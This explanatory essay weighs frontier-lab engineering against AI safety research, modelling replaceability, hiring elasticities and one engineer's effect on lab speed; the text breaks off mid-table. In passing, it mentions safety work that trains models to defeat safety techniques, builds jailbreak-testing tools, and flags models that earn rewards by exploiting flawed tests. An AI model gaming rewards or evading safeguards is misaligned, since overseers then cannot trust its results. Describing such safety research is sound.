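# Replaceability and capabilities spillover in choosing between lab engineering and AI safety research

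## Lab engineering, safety research and counterfactual impact

Software engineers who worry about the risks of advanced AI often have to choose between two kinds of work. They can help a frontier lab, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, build the most capable general AI models. Or they can look for a safety research role, in which they would direct or carry out research on keeping AI systems from causing a catastrophe. Frontier labs, nonprofits, universities and government institutes all offer safety research roles, so the choice is more about the job than the employer.

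A strong software engineer with an offer to build training infrastructure at a frontier lab could look for a job in safety research instead. OpenAI's advertisement for one such infrastructure job, *Software Engineer, Platform Systems*, lists pay of $380,000 to $500,000 a year plus equity. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the social-impact careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says a strong software engineer could apply straight away for jobs carrying out experimental safety research, even without a background in machine learning. The guide also warns that these jobs are hard to get, so the engineer would be trading a firm offer for an uncertain search.

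A common argument for choosing safety research over lab engineering is that the lab would have hired another engineer anyway, that the engineering speeds up AI, and that good safety researchers are hard to find. Weighing this argument requires knowing roughly what each job involves and how being replaceable affects a person's impact.

### Four jobs

A lab engineer is a software or machine-learning engineer at a frontier lab whose job is not specifically about safety. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to work together, and one slow or broken machine can hold up the rest. At OpenAI, a Platform Systems engineer writes the software that finds such machines, traces where a training job loses time, and helps colleagues fix it. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, RL Training Infra* describes a related job on reinforcement learning runs, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for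 what it does. This engineer works on whatever is blocking the run that day, perhaps a hardware failure or a numerical error, and helps researchers add features such as memory. OpenAI tells applicants that its training systems are "foundational to OpenAI's research velocity", which is a recruiting claim rather than a measurement.

Engineers on a lab's safety team often have implementation roles, in which they build known safety measures into production models. In Anthropic's *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* role, for example, the engineer trains classifiers that flag attempts at misuse and builds pipelines that generate artificial examples to train them on. The work supports the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's commitments on the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Anthropic also advertises a similar job that includes putting the detectors into the live product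 and reviewing user reports of suspicious accounts. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) expect Google DeepMind's safety team to devote a growing share of its effort to putting its research into practice.

A research contributor mainly carries out research projects. The work described in Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Alignment Science* is fairly typical. Contributors test safety techniques by training language models to get around them. They also build tools for testing jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules), write questions that test how models reason, and supply figures and text for papers. Most of this is programming. Some contributors do theoretical work instead and spend much of their time on proofs, but 80,000 Hours finds fewer openings for this.

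Research leads choose and direct projects. They program less than contributors and rely more on research taste, a sense of which questions are worth pursuing. Rohin Shah leads Google DeepMind's safety team. In *AGI safety and alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, Shah (2025) explains that team members pick their own projects, provided that they can persuade him the project has a plausible route to reducing risk and can find enough colleagues to join. He guessed that his own views drove about half of the team's priorities, but called the number completely made up. Over the previous year, around ten team members had mentored about 50 external researchers, who produced about 25 papers.

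"Toward an O*NET for AI R&D" (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, sorts more than sixty tasks at frontier labs under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. A lab engineer spends most of the week on "build" and "run" tasks, and the "run" tasks include monitoring training runs and maintaining the hardware. An engineer in an implementation role also spends most of the week building and running things, but works on misuse detectors instead of training software. A research contributor does some of this too but spends more time analyzing and writing up results, and only the lead spends much of the week deciding.

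AI agents have changed the hands-on part of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. Agents wrote code, monitored runs and fixed broken experiments. High-level planning made up a minimal share of their output, and people still set the priorities. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Lab engineers and research contributors therefore spend more of their day delegating and checking work, while the lead's job of choosing what to work on has changed less.

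### Where the line between engineer and researcher falls

Labs used to divide their technical staff into researchers, who usually had doctorates and chose the questions, and engineers, who built the systems needed to answer them. Google DeepMind's safety team still advertised separate posts in February 2025. Shah wanted research scientists to have a PhD or comparable research skill, but did not expect research engineers to have a PhD. By July 2026 the team thought of everyone it hired as a "member of technical staff", though some leaned towards science and others towards engineering. Farquhar and Shah expect researchers to be fairly skilled engineers. They allow coding agents in every engineering interview and think most candidates who refuse to use them will fail.

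Anthropic had already given research and engineering hires the same title, arguing in *Join the team*, a 2025 careers page, that large models had dissolved the boundary between the two. According to its newer careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, engineers are authors on all of the company's papers, often first authors. One of its safety openings is titled *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. But the company found in 2025 that its candidates still fell into two distinct groups, and it built its interviews around them, which is why it tells engineers to apply as engineers. In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, employees also place themselves on a five-point scale from "all research" to "all engineering".

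The same blurring occurs at other companies. Piskala (2026), in *The AI Roles Continuum*, compared job descriptions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft and found that jobs with different titles required largely the same skills. According to Piskala, research scientists and research engineers still differ mostly in rank, pay and theoretical background. At Meta, a "research scientist" may mainly do software engineering. Piskala draws heavily on the companies' own recruiting material, which is better evidence of the skills they want than of who gets to choose the research.

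A job title is thus a poor guide for someone choosing between two offers, because an engineer could write much the same kind of code in a capabilities job and in a safety job. It still matters who picks the research questions, although 80,000 Hours says the boundary between contributor and lead is becoming blurry at some large labs. The purpose and effects of the work matter more for this decision.

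### Capabilities work and safety work

Capabilities work mainly makes AI systems more capable or speeds up their development. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pre-training* role is a clear example. Pre-training is the early stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The role's sample projects include speeding up attention (the part of a model that relates each word to the others) and scaling training jobs to thousands of chips. An engineer who reduces the computing time needed to train a model lets the lab train a better one on the same budget.

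Safety work is meant to reduce the chance that AI systems cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's experiments in which contributors train a model to defeat a safety technique are a clear example. They show whether the lab can rely on the technique and do little to make the model more useful to customers.

One definition goes by the effect of the work and the other by its intention, so the same piece of work can meet both. In monitoring training runs, for example, OpenAI treats catching bugs and catching misaligned behaviour as parts of one step in its research process. Building a tool that flags when a model earns its rewards by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task would be both safety work and capabilities work. A safety researcher would want the tool to catch a model that is learning to cheat, and the product team would want it to avoid wasting computing time on a model that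 does not do the job.

Capabilities work can also build career capital, meaning the skills, contacts, reputation and savings that make later work more effective, and this complicates the choice. An engineer might take the infrastructure job as training for a safety role a few years later. 80,000 Hours advises people who want to become good machine-learning engineers to get a machine-learning engineering job, and considers leading AI companies probably the best places to do so. It also warns that such jobs may advance capabilities and do harm.

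### Counterfactual impact

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if someone takes a job and what would have happened if they had not. The standard illustration comes from 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). A surgeon performs 100 life-saving operations, but without that surgeon the hospital would probably have hired another, who would have done many of the same operations. If the other surgeon would have done, say, 90 of them, the first surgeon's counterfactual impact is 10 lives. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same work, and in this example it is high.

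Even if a post stays empty, some of the 100 patients may still be treated. In 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 2)*, a doctor who had left practice in the UK pointed out that his colleagues would have taken over his most important tasks and dropped their own least important ones, so the health service lost its least important work.

Counterfactual impact can be negative even when the visible result is good. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* describes a bystander who pushes paramedics aside and revives an injured person, but damages the patient's spine. The paramedics would have achieved a full recovery. Taking a job can likewise do net harm if the person who takes it is worse at it than the person who would otherwise have had it.

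People have stretched this reasoning too far, partly because 80,000 Hours, which made it popular, sometimes presented it too simply. The organisation apologised for this in 2015. It had seen some people excuse harmful jobs on the grounds that someone else would do the harm anyway, and others dismiss good jobs for the same reason. Both groups had assumed that replacement is nearly complete. If a job's counterfactual effect is half of its visible effect, a large harm or benefit still matters. Under many ethical theories, it is also wrong to harm a person even when somebody else is about to do it, so a low counterfactual impact may not excuse a harmful job.

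### The argument in three claims

Applied to the engineer with the offer, the argument for research contains three separate claims:

- The lab engineer is replaceable. If this applicant declines, someone else will do much the same work.
- The engineering speeds up AI. Better training infrastructure brings highly capable systems closer.
- Safety researchers are scarce. If this applicant does not do the research, much of it will go undone.

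These claims rest on different facts, though people tend to make them together. Replaceability depends on who else applied. Suppose a lab has twenty equally good candidates to maintain its tracing tools. Whoever it hires is replaceable, whether or not the tools speed up AI. If the lab is held back by a shortage of chips, better tools may change very little; OpenAI counts computing power among the limits on its progress. Now suppose only a handful of people can keep training jobs running on a new kind of supercomputer, and the lab would leave the post empty if the engineer it chose turned it down. That engineer is hardly replaceable, and the work speeds up AI considerably.

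Neither case shows whether safety researchers are scarce, because that depends on a different labour market. Safety nonprofits could have more good applicants than positions while labs compete for systems engineers, or the reverse could be true. The field could also lack one kind of researcher and have plenty of another. 80,000 Hours, for instance, attributes the difficulty of getting safety jobs to a shortage of managers.

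The claims also support different conclusions, and two of them are in tension. Replaceability implies that the lab loses little when the engineer turns the offer down, but that alone is no reason to do research. It also reduces the harm of accepting. If an equally able engineer would have started in the same week, highly capable AI arrives on the same date either way, leaving aside what the displaced engineer does instead. The worry about speeding up AI therefore applies most strongly to an applicant whom the lab could not easily replace, and it also assumes that getting such AI sooner makes a catastrophe more likely. Scarcity does give a reason to choose research, but only to someone who would be good at it.

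## What happens to a job when one applicant turns it down

When an applicant turns down an offer, the employer may hire the runner-up, raise the pay, keep looking or leave the post empty. A runner-up who takes the job gives up something else, which may open a place for another person. Most of the writing on these effects comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The discussion began with people considering "earning to give", which meant taking a well-paid job, in some cases a harmful one, in order to donate much of the pay. The same reasoning applies to an engineer choosing between a frontier lab and safety research.

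### The next candidate

In the simplest model, the number of posts is fixed and the runner-up does the same work, perhaps slightly worse. The applicant's counterfactual impact is the difference between what they would achieve in the job and what the runner-up would. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines a graduate called Sophie who could save ten lives a week as a charity worker. Such jobs attract many applicants, so if Sophie declined, the charity would hire someone a little less efficient, who might save nine. By taking the job, she saves one extra life a week. The difference can be zero, as in Jeff Kaufman's *Replaceability* (2012), where a surgeon retires early and other surgeons save everyone she would have saved.

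MacAskill used the model to argue for earning to give, because someone else would do Sophie's charity work, but the next person in a lucrative job would probably donate very little. He guessed that a typical graduate could do 40 times as much good by donating. He assumed that the donations would pay for two charity workers, that their charity would be ten times as cost-effective, and that half of the good from the original charity job would have happened anyway. He was much more cautious in that last assumption than in his example, where nine of the ten lives would have been saved anyway. He conceded in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complicated.

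MacAskill also applies the model to harmful jobs. If Sophie turns down a job as a petrochemical engineer, someone else takes it and the company emits about as much carbon dioxide. He concludes that her taking the job leaves nobody worse off and that her donations make some people better off. 80,000 Hours' *The replaceability effect*, an early post about investment banking, made a similar case, but acknowledged that some harm remains and that nobody should take such a job without a plan to do something pretty good with it.

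This model depends on the gap between the top candidate and the next one. Robert Wiblin estimated that gap in 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds* (2019), using a spreadsheet to draw imaginary applicants at random and compare the best two. If ability follows a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the gap shrinks as more people apply and levels out at around 0.3 standard deviations. If ability follows a lognormal distribution, in which a few people are far better than the rest, the gap can grow with the number of applicants. A bigger pool contains more people who are nearly as good as the best, but it is also more likely to contain someone exceptional, so hundreds of applications do not prove that the top candidate is replaceable.

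The result depends on how long the tail of exceptional people is. With a shorter tail, Wiblin found that the gap stayed the same however many people applied. He was very unsure which distribution fits real jobs. Some evidence he had seen suggested a normal distribution even for doctors, though he suspected academic researchers vary more. Employers also misjudge candidates, and the gap narrowed when Wiblin added these errors to the spreadsheet. It may narrow further because people who would be very bad at a job, or much too good for it, tend not to apply.

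If an employer hires ten people at once and one of them declines, it hires the eleventh-best applicant instead. In the lognormal version, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants is only a twentieth of the gap between the best two, so the tenth and eleventh are almost interchangeable. The best applicant is much harder to replace, because the replacement would still be the eleventh.

### A labour market

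Employers do not usually have a fixed number of jobs to fill. When one more person is willing to do a kind of work, hiring becomes slightly cheaper or easier, and employers fill slightly more jobs. The share of a job that person adds is the expected size of that increase. Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan set out the standard economic analysis in *What does economics tell us about replaceability*, a 2014 post he wrote for 80,000 Hours.

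The share depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of demand, *d*, is the percentage increase in the number of workers employers want when the wage falls by 1%. The elasticity of supply, *s*, is the percentage of workers who leave for other occupations when the wage falls by 1%. Both are written as positive numbers.

Suppose *L* people work in an occupation and one more becomes willing to join at the current wage. The extra competition lowers the wage by a tiny fraction, *x*.

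- Employers create *d·x·L* new jobs, because labour is cheaper.
- Other workers give up *s·x·L* jobs, because the pay is lower.
- Together these make room for exactly one newcomer, so *d·x·L + s·x·L* = 1, and *x* = 1/(*L*(*d + s*)).
- The share of a job added, *a*, is the number of new jobs: *a = d·x·L = d/(d + s)*.

The size of the occupation cancels out. If employers would hire the same number of people at any wage, *d* and the share are both zero. If a tiny fall in the wage leads them to hire far more people, the share approaches 1.

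Suppose an occupation has 10,000 engineers who each earn $200,000, and the demand elasticity is 1. If labour is plentiful, because many people in neighbouring occupations could do the work and move easily in and out, the supply elasticity might be 3. One more engineer then lowers the wage by $5, and on average employers add a quarter of a job and three quarters of a person goes elsewhere. If labour is scarce, because few people have the skills and those who do have little reason to leave, the supply elasticity might be 0.25. One more engineer then lowers the wage by $16, and employers add 0.8 of a job on average.

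Most of the time, one applicant would not change the wage or the number of jobs at all. The $5 change in the wage and the fractions of a job are averages. If a thousand extra engineers would lead employers to create 250 jobs, each accounts for a quarter of a job on average, even if firms adjust only occasionally and in large steps. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan compares this to a firm that ignores small changes until one happens to make it reconsider how many people it employs.

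The share may not be high even when skills are scarce, because demand can be inelastic too. An employer that cannot easily do without specialists will hire nearly the same number whatever the wage. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan thinks supply and demand are both inelastic for qualified doctors in the UK. People who have spent years training in medicine rarely want to leave it, and hospitals can only partly substitute nurses for doctors. If the two elasticities are equal, the share is 0.5.

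His estimates for other kinds of work vary widely:

| Kind of work | Share of a job added | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| UK barristers and medical students | About 0 | The number of training places is capped |
| Banking and consultancy | Below 0.5 | Workers can easily move to other industries |
| Qualified UK doctors | 0.5 to 0.6 | Neither hospitals nor doctors respond much to pay |
| Charities | Perhaps 0.5 to 1 | Staff want to stay in the sector even if pay falls |
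| Highly specialised employers, such as the charity evaluator GiveWell | Close to 1 | They struggle to find anyone who meets their criteria |

A binding minimum wage has the same effect as a cap. If garment workers already outnumber the jobs available at the legal minimum, one more willing worker cannot push the wage down, so employers have no reason to hire more people. But where a few firms do most of the hiring, O'Keeffe-O'Donovan expects the share to be slightly higher than in a competitive market.

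These are informed guesses, because economists have rarely measured both elasticities for a single occupation and their estimates can differ widely. Of two studies of how readily nurses move to or from an individual hospital, one put the supply elasticity at 1.3 to 3.8 and the other at 0.1. With a demand elasticity of 1, those figures would imply a share from 0.2 to 0.9. Todd, who led 80,000 Hours at the time, gave a range of 0.2 to 0.8 for ordinary labour markets and later guessed an average of 0.5. That average is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else about a market, but any direct evidence about the employer should take precedence.

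The state of the economy also matters. According to *Modeling Migration-Induced Unemployment* (2023), firms absorb fewer newcomers when jobs are scarce, so more newcomers stay out of work and compete with local workers for the available jobs. The paper also cites evidence from Germany that an influx of workers raises local unemployment because fewer local people get hired, not because more lose their jobs. If the same is true of skilled work, a new engineer probably displaces another applicant rather than a current employee, and an engineer who joins during a hiring boom should add more to the total number of engineers employed than one who joins during a round of layoffs.

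### Hiring everyone above a bar

Some employers hire everyone who is good enough, rather than filling a set number of posts, and would hire more if they could find them. When such a firm hires one applicant, it does not reject another as a result, so the share of a job added is close to 1. Ben Kuhn argued this in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, drawing on his experience in software and finance. His main example was Jane Street, a trading firm popular with people earning to give. He thought technical talent was so scarce that Jane Street might not find many more people even if it raised pay substantially. He admitted that his evidence was anecdotal.

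Paul Christiano, who later became a prominent AI safety researcher, replied that firms slowly raise their hiring bar as more people enter finance and lower it as people leave. A firm hires anyone who will make it money, and how much a trader makes depends on how crowded the industry is. One more hire at Jane Street could keep someone from getting a job at another firm years later, without anybody noticing the connection. Christiano expected the overall effect to be much closer to the supply-and-demand answer than to a full extra job.

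The two views are compatible if they apply to different time scales. In *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), Todd describes a startup with 50 employees that could eventually use a thousand. Until it reaches that size, which may take years, each good hire adds to the staff without displacing anyone. People often leave a job within a few years, so Christiano's adjustment may come too late to matter to the person choosing. But Todd also says that such a startup may be short of managers' time, which is a reason to think the share is below 1. If a manager can train only two people this year, a third good applicant has to wait, and whoever takes one of the two places displaces someone.

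Even an employer that will certainly find a replacement may need time to do so. If a lab would take three months to fill a post that the applicant would hold for three years, a twelfth of the work goes undone, and some of that work may be urgent.

### Chains of displaced candidates

The runner-up for a job usually finds another one, and may displace someone there. Todd (2012) called this the Iteration Effect in a thesis on replaceability, *Which ethical careers make a difference*, and criticised the simple comparison between an applicant and the next candidate for leaving it out.

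*Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, a 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a software developer who joins Charity A. The runner-up goes to Charity B, which would otherwise have hired someone weaker. That weaker developer goes to Charity C and replaces someone who was not really qualified. All three charities gain, even though the developer at Charity A may be only slightly better than the runner-up.

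Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the four developers would produce 10, 9, 7 and 4 units of good in any of the three jobs. With the best developer in the field, the charities employ the top three and get 26 units. Without that person, they employ the other three and get 20. The difference is 6, although the best developer is only 1 unit better than the runner-up. Each job goes to the next-best developer, and the losses add up to (10 − 9) + (9 − 7) + (7 − 4) = 10 − 4. When all the jobs are equally useful and everyone moves up a place, the applicant adds the difference between their own output and that of the person who would get into the field only if the applicant stayed out.

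Sports statisticians use a similar idea when they rate a baseball player by how many more games the team wins with that player than with a substitute who is just good enough to fill in.

Computer simulations of career choices have tested how much difference this makes. Each run created two fields, A and B, drew people's talent and the usefulness of jobs from lognormal distributions, and gave the most talented people the most useful jobs, leaving the rest without work. It then picked one employed person at random from each field to represent how well the chooser would do there. The simulations compared several rules for choosing a field. One was based only on the chooser's own output, another on the gap between the chooser and the next candidate, and another on the gap between the chooser and a person who barely gets a job in the field. The benchmark was the total output of everyone in both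 fields. The table shows how often each rule picked Field A in 10,000 runs.

| Fields | Own output | Gap to next candidate | Gap to barely hired person | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, with 1,000 people and 100 jobs each | 49.9% | 50.7% | 50.0% | 50.1% |
| Same sizes, but people in A are more talented | 69.6% | 62.3% | 61.8% | 62.4% |
| A has 1,000 people and 100 jobs; B has 100 people and 10 jobs | 50.7% | 26.0% | 53.4% | 49.4% |
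| A has 1,000 people and 100 jobs; B has 200 people and 100 jobs | 67.9% | 55.8% | 56.2% | 56.5% |

Comparing the applicant with the next candidate gave badly wrong results when one field was much smaller than the other. People in a small field tend to differ more in ability, so the next candidate looks like a poor substitute, and this comparison favoured the small field about three times in four. The benchmark favoured neither field, because the whole chain shifts and the size of any one step matters little. Looking only at the applicant's own output favoured fields with more talented people or fiercer competition for jobs. Comparing the applicant with someone who was barely hired gave results close to the benchmark throughout.

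The simulations are more useful for exposing a mistake than for choosing a method. They held the number of jobs fixed, so the share of a job added was zero, and they filled every vacancy at once. They also assumed that people without a job in the field contributed nothing and that everyone worked towards the same goal. In a real market, some displaced candidates would do useful work elsewhere, and others might do harm. The percentages show only how often each rule picked Field A, so two rules could have the same percentage but disagree about many individual choices. A real applicant may also struggle to identify who would only just get into the field, or even which field to count.

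Chains can also end quickly. Arden Koehler, who interviewed Todd in 2020, pointed out that if the world had only a hundred good openings on a problem, the person displaced from the hundredth would have nowhere useful to go. Todd agreed that this would make the applicant more replaceable, but said the displaced person could still take an ordinary job and donate some of the pay.

### Putting the models together

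A single formula can hold all of these effects:

*N = a·w + (1 − a)(w − w′ + e)*

*N* is the applicant's counterfactual impact from taking the job, and *a* is the share of a job added. The applicant's work is worth *w*, and the replacement's would be worth *w′*. *e* is the net value of what the replacement does elsewhere, including any further displacement this causes. With probability *a*, the job would not have existed without the applicant, who then adds all of *w*. Otherwise, the applicant adds only the improvement over the replacement, *w* − *w′*, plus *e*.

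In the example of the three charities, no jobs are added, so *a* is 0. The best developer improves on the runner-up by 1 unit at Charity A. The runner-up then adds 2 at Charity B and the next developer adds 3 at Charity C, so *e* is 5 and *N* is 6, as before. Setting *e* at 9, the runner-up's whole output at Charity B, would be wrong because someone else would have done most of that work.

Suppose an applicant would produce 10 units in a good job and the replacement would produce 8. If accepting the job adds only 0.5 of a job to the total, and the displaced person would produce 3 units elsewhere, the net effect of accepting is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (10 − 8 + 3) = 7.5 units, or three quarters of the visible effect of 10.

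Suppose an applicant would do 10 units of harm in a job, and a less effective replacement would do 8. The share is again 0.5, and the displaced person has no effect elsewhere. The result is 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × (−10 + 8) = −6, so replaceability removes 4 of the 10 units of harm. It would remove all 10 only if the applicant added no share of a job and was no better at the work than the replacement, and the displaced person did nothing harmful elsewhere.

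Sophie, MacAskill's petrochemical engineer, meets those conditions only because he assumes that someone equally productive would certainly take the job. With a share of 0.5 instead, half of the extra emissions would be due to her, and her charity work would save 5.5 additional lives a week instead of 1.

Rearranging the formula as *N = w − (1 − a)(w′ − e)* shows when replaceability makes no difference. If the displaced person does as much good elsewhere as they would have done in the job, *e* equals *w′* and the applicant gets credit for all 10 units in the good job. Todd made the same point in words, saying that either nobody else could have done the job, or somebody could have and is now free to do something else. Likewise, if the displaced candidate goes on to do 8 units of harm at another company, the applicant to the harmful job is responsible for the full 10.

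The formula relies on guesses, and *w* is easy to overestimate. An extra post usually adds less than the average post, for the same reason that the UK health service lost only its least important work when a doctor left. Todd thinks a very small organisation may be an exception, because an additional person lets everyone specialise. The formula also leaves out what the applicant would do after declining, so comparing two offers requires working out *N* for each.

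### Why 80,000 Hours changed its advice

Besides threshold hiring, Kuhn pointed out that firms cannot judge applicants well, applicants do not know what others earn, and outsiders rarely learn why a firm hired one person over another. He concluded that the counterfactual is nearly impossible to work out in general, and that nobody should use replaceability as an all-purpose defence of harmful jobs. Christiano agreed that many, perhaps most, appeals to replaceability made people's reasoning worse. But he did not think that ignorance was a reason to assume that one more applicant means one more person doing the job. Without better information, he would fall back on supply and demand. Christiano's argument is stronger, since someone who knows nothing about a firm's hiring has no more reason to assume that an extra applicant adds one worker than that they add none. But a supply-and-demand estimate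 still attributes a substantial part of the harm to the person who takes the job, which was Kuhn's main concern.

Todd wrote in the comments on Kuhn's post that 80,000 Hours had never said that replaceability reduces a person's direct impact to zero. But in his 2015 apology, he wrote that 80,000 Hours had sometimes suggested in its early days that direct impact was typically close to zero, and had used this as a partial defence of potentially harmful careers.

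Todd gave several reasons for putting less weight on the idea. The employer may be unable to find anyone else at the same salary (a higher *a*). The top candidate may be much better than the next, as employers often report (a wider gap between *w* and *w′*). The person who misses out may go to another organisation that does good (a positive *e*). All three increase the good an applicant does by taking a good job. The first two count against accepting a harmful job, because an unfilled vacancy or a less capable replacement would have meant less harm.

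Todd still thought that advice on socially useful careers paid too little attention to what would have happened anyway, and that large donations were hard to replace because so few people make them. But the full argument was too complicated for most readers, and the short version misled them. In hindsight, he thought it might have been better not to draw attention to replaceability at all. He worried that the short version had discouraged some people from applying even to 80,000 Hours.

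He advised candidates to ask the employer what it would do if it could not hire them. Failing that, he recommended looking at how much good the organisation does, how well the job suits them and what career capital it offers. By 2020 he was describing replaceability as a relatively small correction, perhaps a factor of two, compared with the much larger uncertainty in estimates of an organisation's impact.

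That is fair when the displaced candidate would do something harmless or mildly useful, but not when their next option is seriously harmful. In the earlier example, the good job is worth 10 units, the replacement is worth 8 and the share is 0.5. If the displaced candidate would go on to do 15 units of harm elsewhere, the result is −1.5, and the applicant would do better to let the other person have the job.

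## How much one more engineer speeds up a frontier lab

A lab engineer's effect on the pace of AI depends on whether the lab would have had as many engineers anyway, and on how much faster a lab moves with one more. The evidence on hiring is fairly good for Anthropic, which had to disclose its finances before listing its shares in November 2026. The speedup from one more engineer is much harder to observe, so estimates have to rely on a simple model.

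### Hiring and pay

Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). That is a net gain of around 200 people a month. Labs also grew this fast in an earlier year, when Anthropic went from 85 people to 300 and OpenAI from 375 to 770, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*.

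A company growing this fast looks more like one that hires everyone above a bar than one with a fixed list of posts, which would put the share of a job added by one more good applicant close to 1. But fast growth alone does not prove that engineers are scarce. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it was a year earlier, and a company with that much new business would hire quickly even if good engineers were easy to find. The share depends on whether Anthropic would have grown even faster with one more good applicant, which it would not have if managers' time is the real limit.

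Pay is better evidence of scarcity. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its employees in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per person per month (about $1.3 million a year), according to Kabir (2026) in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*. A company has little reason to pay that much if it can get equally good people for less. Much of the pay is stock, though, and its value depends on investors as well as on what a lab must offer to hire people. Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down* that the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the price of the share sale. That figure is weaker evidence of scarcity than it seems, because early employees received their shares when the company was worth a small fraction of its present value. High pay also doesn't show what share of a job one more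 engineer adds, because that depends on the elasticities of supply and demand.

Rival companies also bid for each other's staff. In September 2026 a researcher left Meta a year after joining with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion, according to Kabir. Companies pay sums like that to only a handful of people, so the figure is a poor guide to the market for infrastructure engineers. Poaching may add little to the field as a whole, since a researcher who moves between two AI companies speeds up one and slows down the other.

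Some candidates hold offers from several labs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks new hires who chose the company for one of its responsible practices to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. When a candidate with several offers declines one, that lab can fill the job with someone who would otherwise have joined another lab, which then has to find a replacement too. Each lab ends up nearly full, so the loss to any one of them looks small even if the labs together are an engineer short. An engineer's effect on the pace of AI as a whole therefore depends on the share of a job they add across all frontier labs.

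80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) rejects the argument that no single applicant makes a difference because labs have so many. It points out that an offer is some evidence that a person would do the work better than the next choice, and that high salaries and fast hiring suggest a shortage of talent. A lab can have many applicants and still be short of engineers. Suppose 10,000 people apply to work on a lab's training systems, 20 of them can do the work to its standard, and the lab would employ 30. The lab rejects 99.8% of its applicants, but if one of the 20 declines, it ends up with one fewer engineer.

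Job listings suggest that for some specialised work, OpenAI hires whoever is good enough rather than filling a fixed number of positions. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a page from a job-alert service, showed 749 open jobs at the company on August 21, 2026. One listing, for a software engineer in collective communication (the software that moves data between chips during training), had been up for 2.3 years. A single position probably didn't stay vacant all that time. More likely, OpenAI left the listing up so that it could keep hiring. But outsiders can't see how many people OpenAI has hired through each listing, and an alignment research listing had also been up for two years, so the page doesn't show that engineers are scarcer than safety researchers.

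Junior staff, however, fell from 27% of Anthropic's technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026 as AI agents took on more work, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which used the company's own records. In an internal survey in April, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The change was especially large for performance engineers, who make code run faster. The total number of technical jobs still grew, because the company tripled in size within a year.

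Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) cites a Guardian report in which outside researchers questioned the study's motives and framing. Anthropic sells the agents in question and was about to sell shares. The counts of junior hires are harder to dispute than the explanation for them, since a company that has grown so large might want more experienced staff anyway. The explanation matters little for a career choice, because either way a junior applicant now competes with many others for a shrinking fraction of the places, and one who is hired probably displaces another junior. A reasonable guess is that a new graduate who takes a job adds less than 0.5 of a job, and an experienced systems engineer adds 0.6 to 0.9.

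### One person among two thousand

A simple way to estimate what an added engineer does is to treat research like factory output, with staff and computing power as the two inputs:

*P = A · L^α · C^(1−α)*

*P* is the pace of progress, *L* is labour, *C* is computing power (compute), and *A* is a constant. The exponent *α* (alpha) lies between 0 and 1. If the lab hires 1% more staff and buys no more chips, it moves about *α*% faster. With *α* at 0.4, doubling the staff makes the lab only 32% faster, because 2^0.4 is about 1.32. Speed grows less than staff because the extra people share the same chips and colleagues have already taken up many of the best ideas.

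Let *N* now stand for the number of technical staff, rather than for counterfactual impact as it did before. The effect of one more person follows in a few steps:

- Going from *N* to *N* + 1 people multiplies labour by 1 + 1/*N*.
- Progress therefore speeds up by a factor of (1 + 1/*N*)^α, which is very close to 1 + *α*/*N* when *N* is large.
- With *α* = 0.4 and *N* = 2,000, *α*/*N* is 0.0002, so the lab moves 0.02% faster.
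- A year has 8,760 hours, and 0.02% of that is about 1.75 hours.

After a year, the extra engineer has put the lab an hour and three quarters ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If the share of a job added is 0.5 and the replacement would have been equally good, the expected gain halves to about 53 minutes. That halving assumes that the displaced candidate leaves frontier AI altogether. If they join a rival lab instead, that lab gains much of the other half.

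Both inputs are illustrative. Two thousand is a guess at the technical staff of a large lab, which also employs many people in sales, recruiting and contract management. The exponent is even less certain, but spending offers a rough check. If a lab divided its budget to get the most progress, the last dollar spent on people would add as much as the last dollar spent on chips, and in this model *α* would equal the share of spending that goes on people. EconoTimes gives Anthropic's costs for the first half of 2026 as $3.152 billion for personnel and $8.945 billion for compute and infrastructure, so personnel account for 26% of the two combined. Excluding the compute that serves customers, which is much of the total, would raise that share, while excluding sales staff would lower it. An exponent of 0.4 is therefore plausible, though perhaps a little high.

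The table changes one assumption at a time from the starting case.

| Assumption | Speed-up of the lab | Time gained per year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case (*α* = 0.4, *N* = 2,000) | 0.020% | 1.75 hours |
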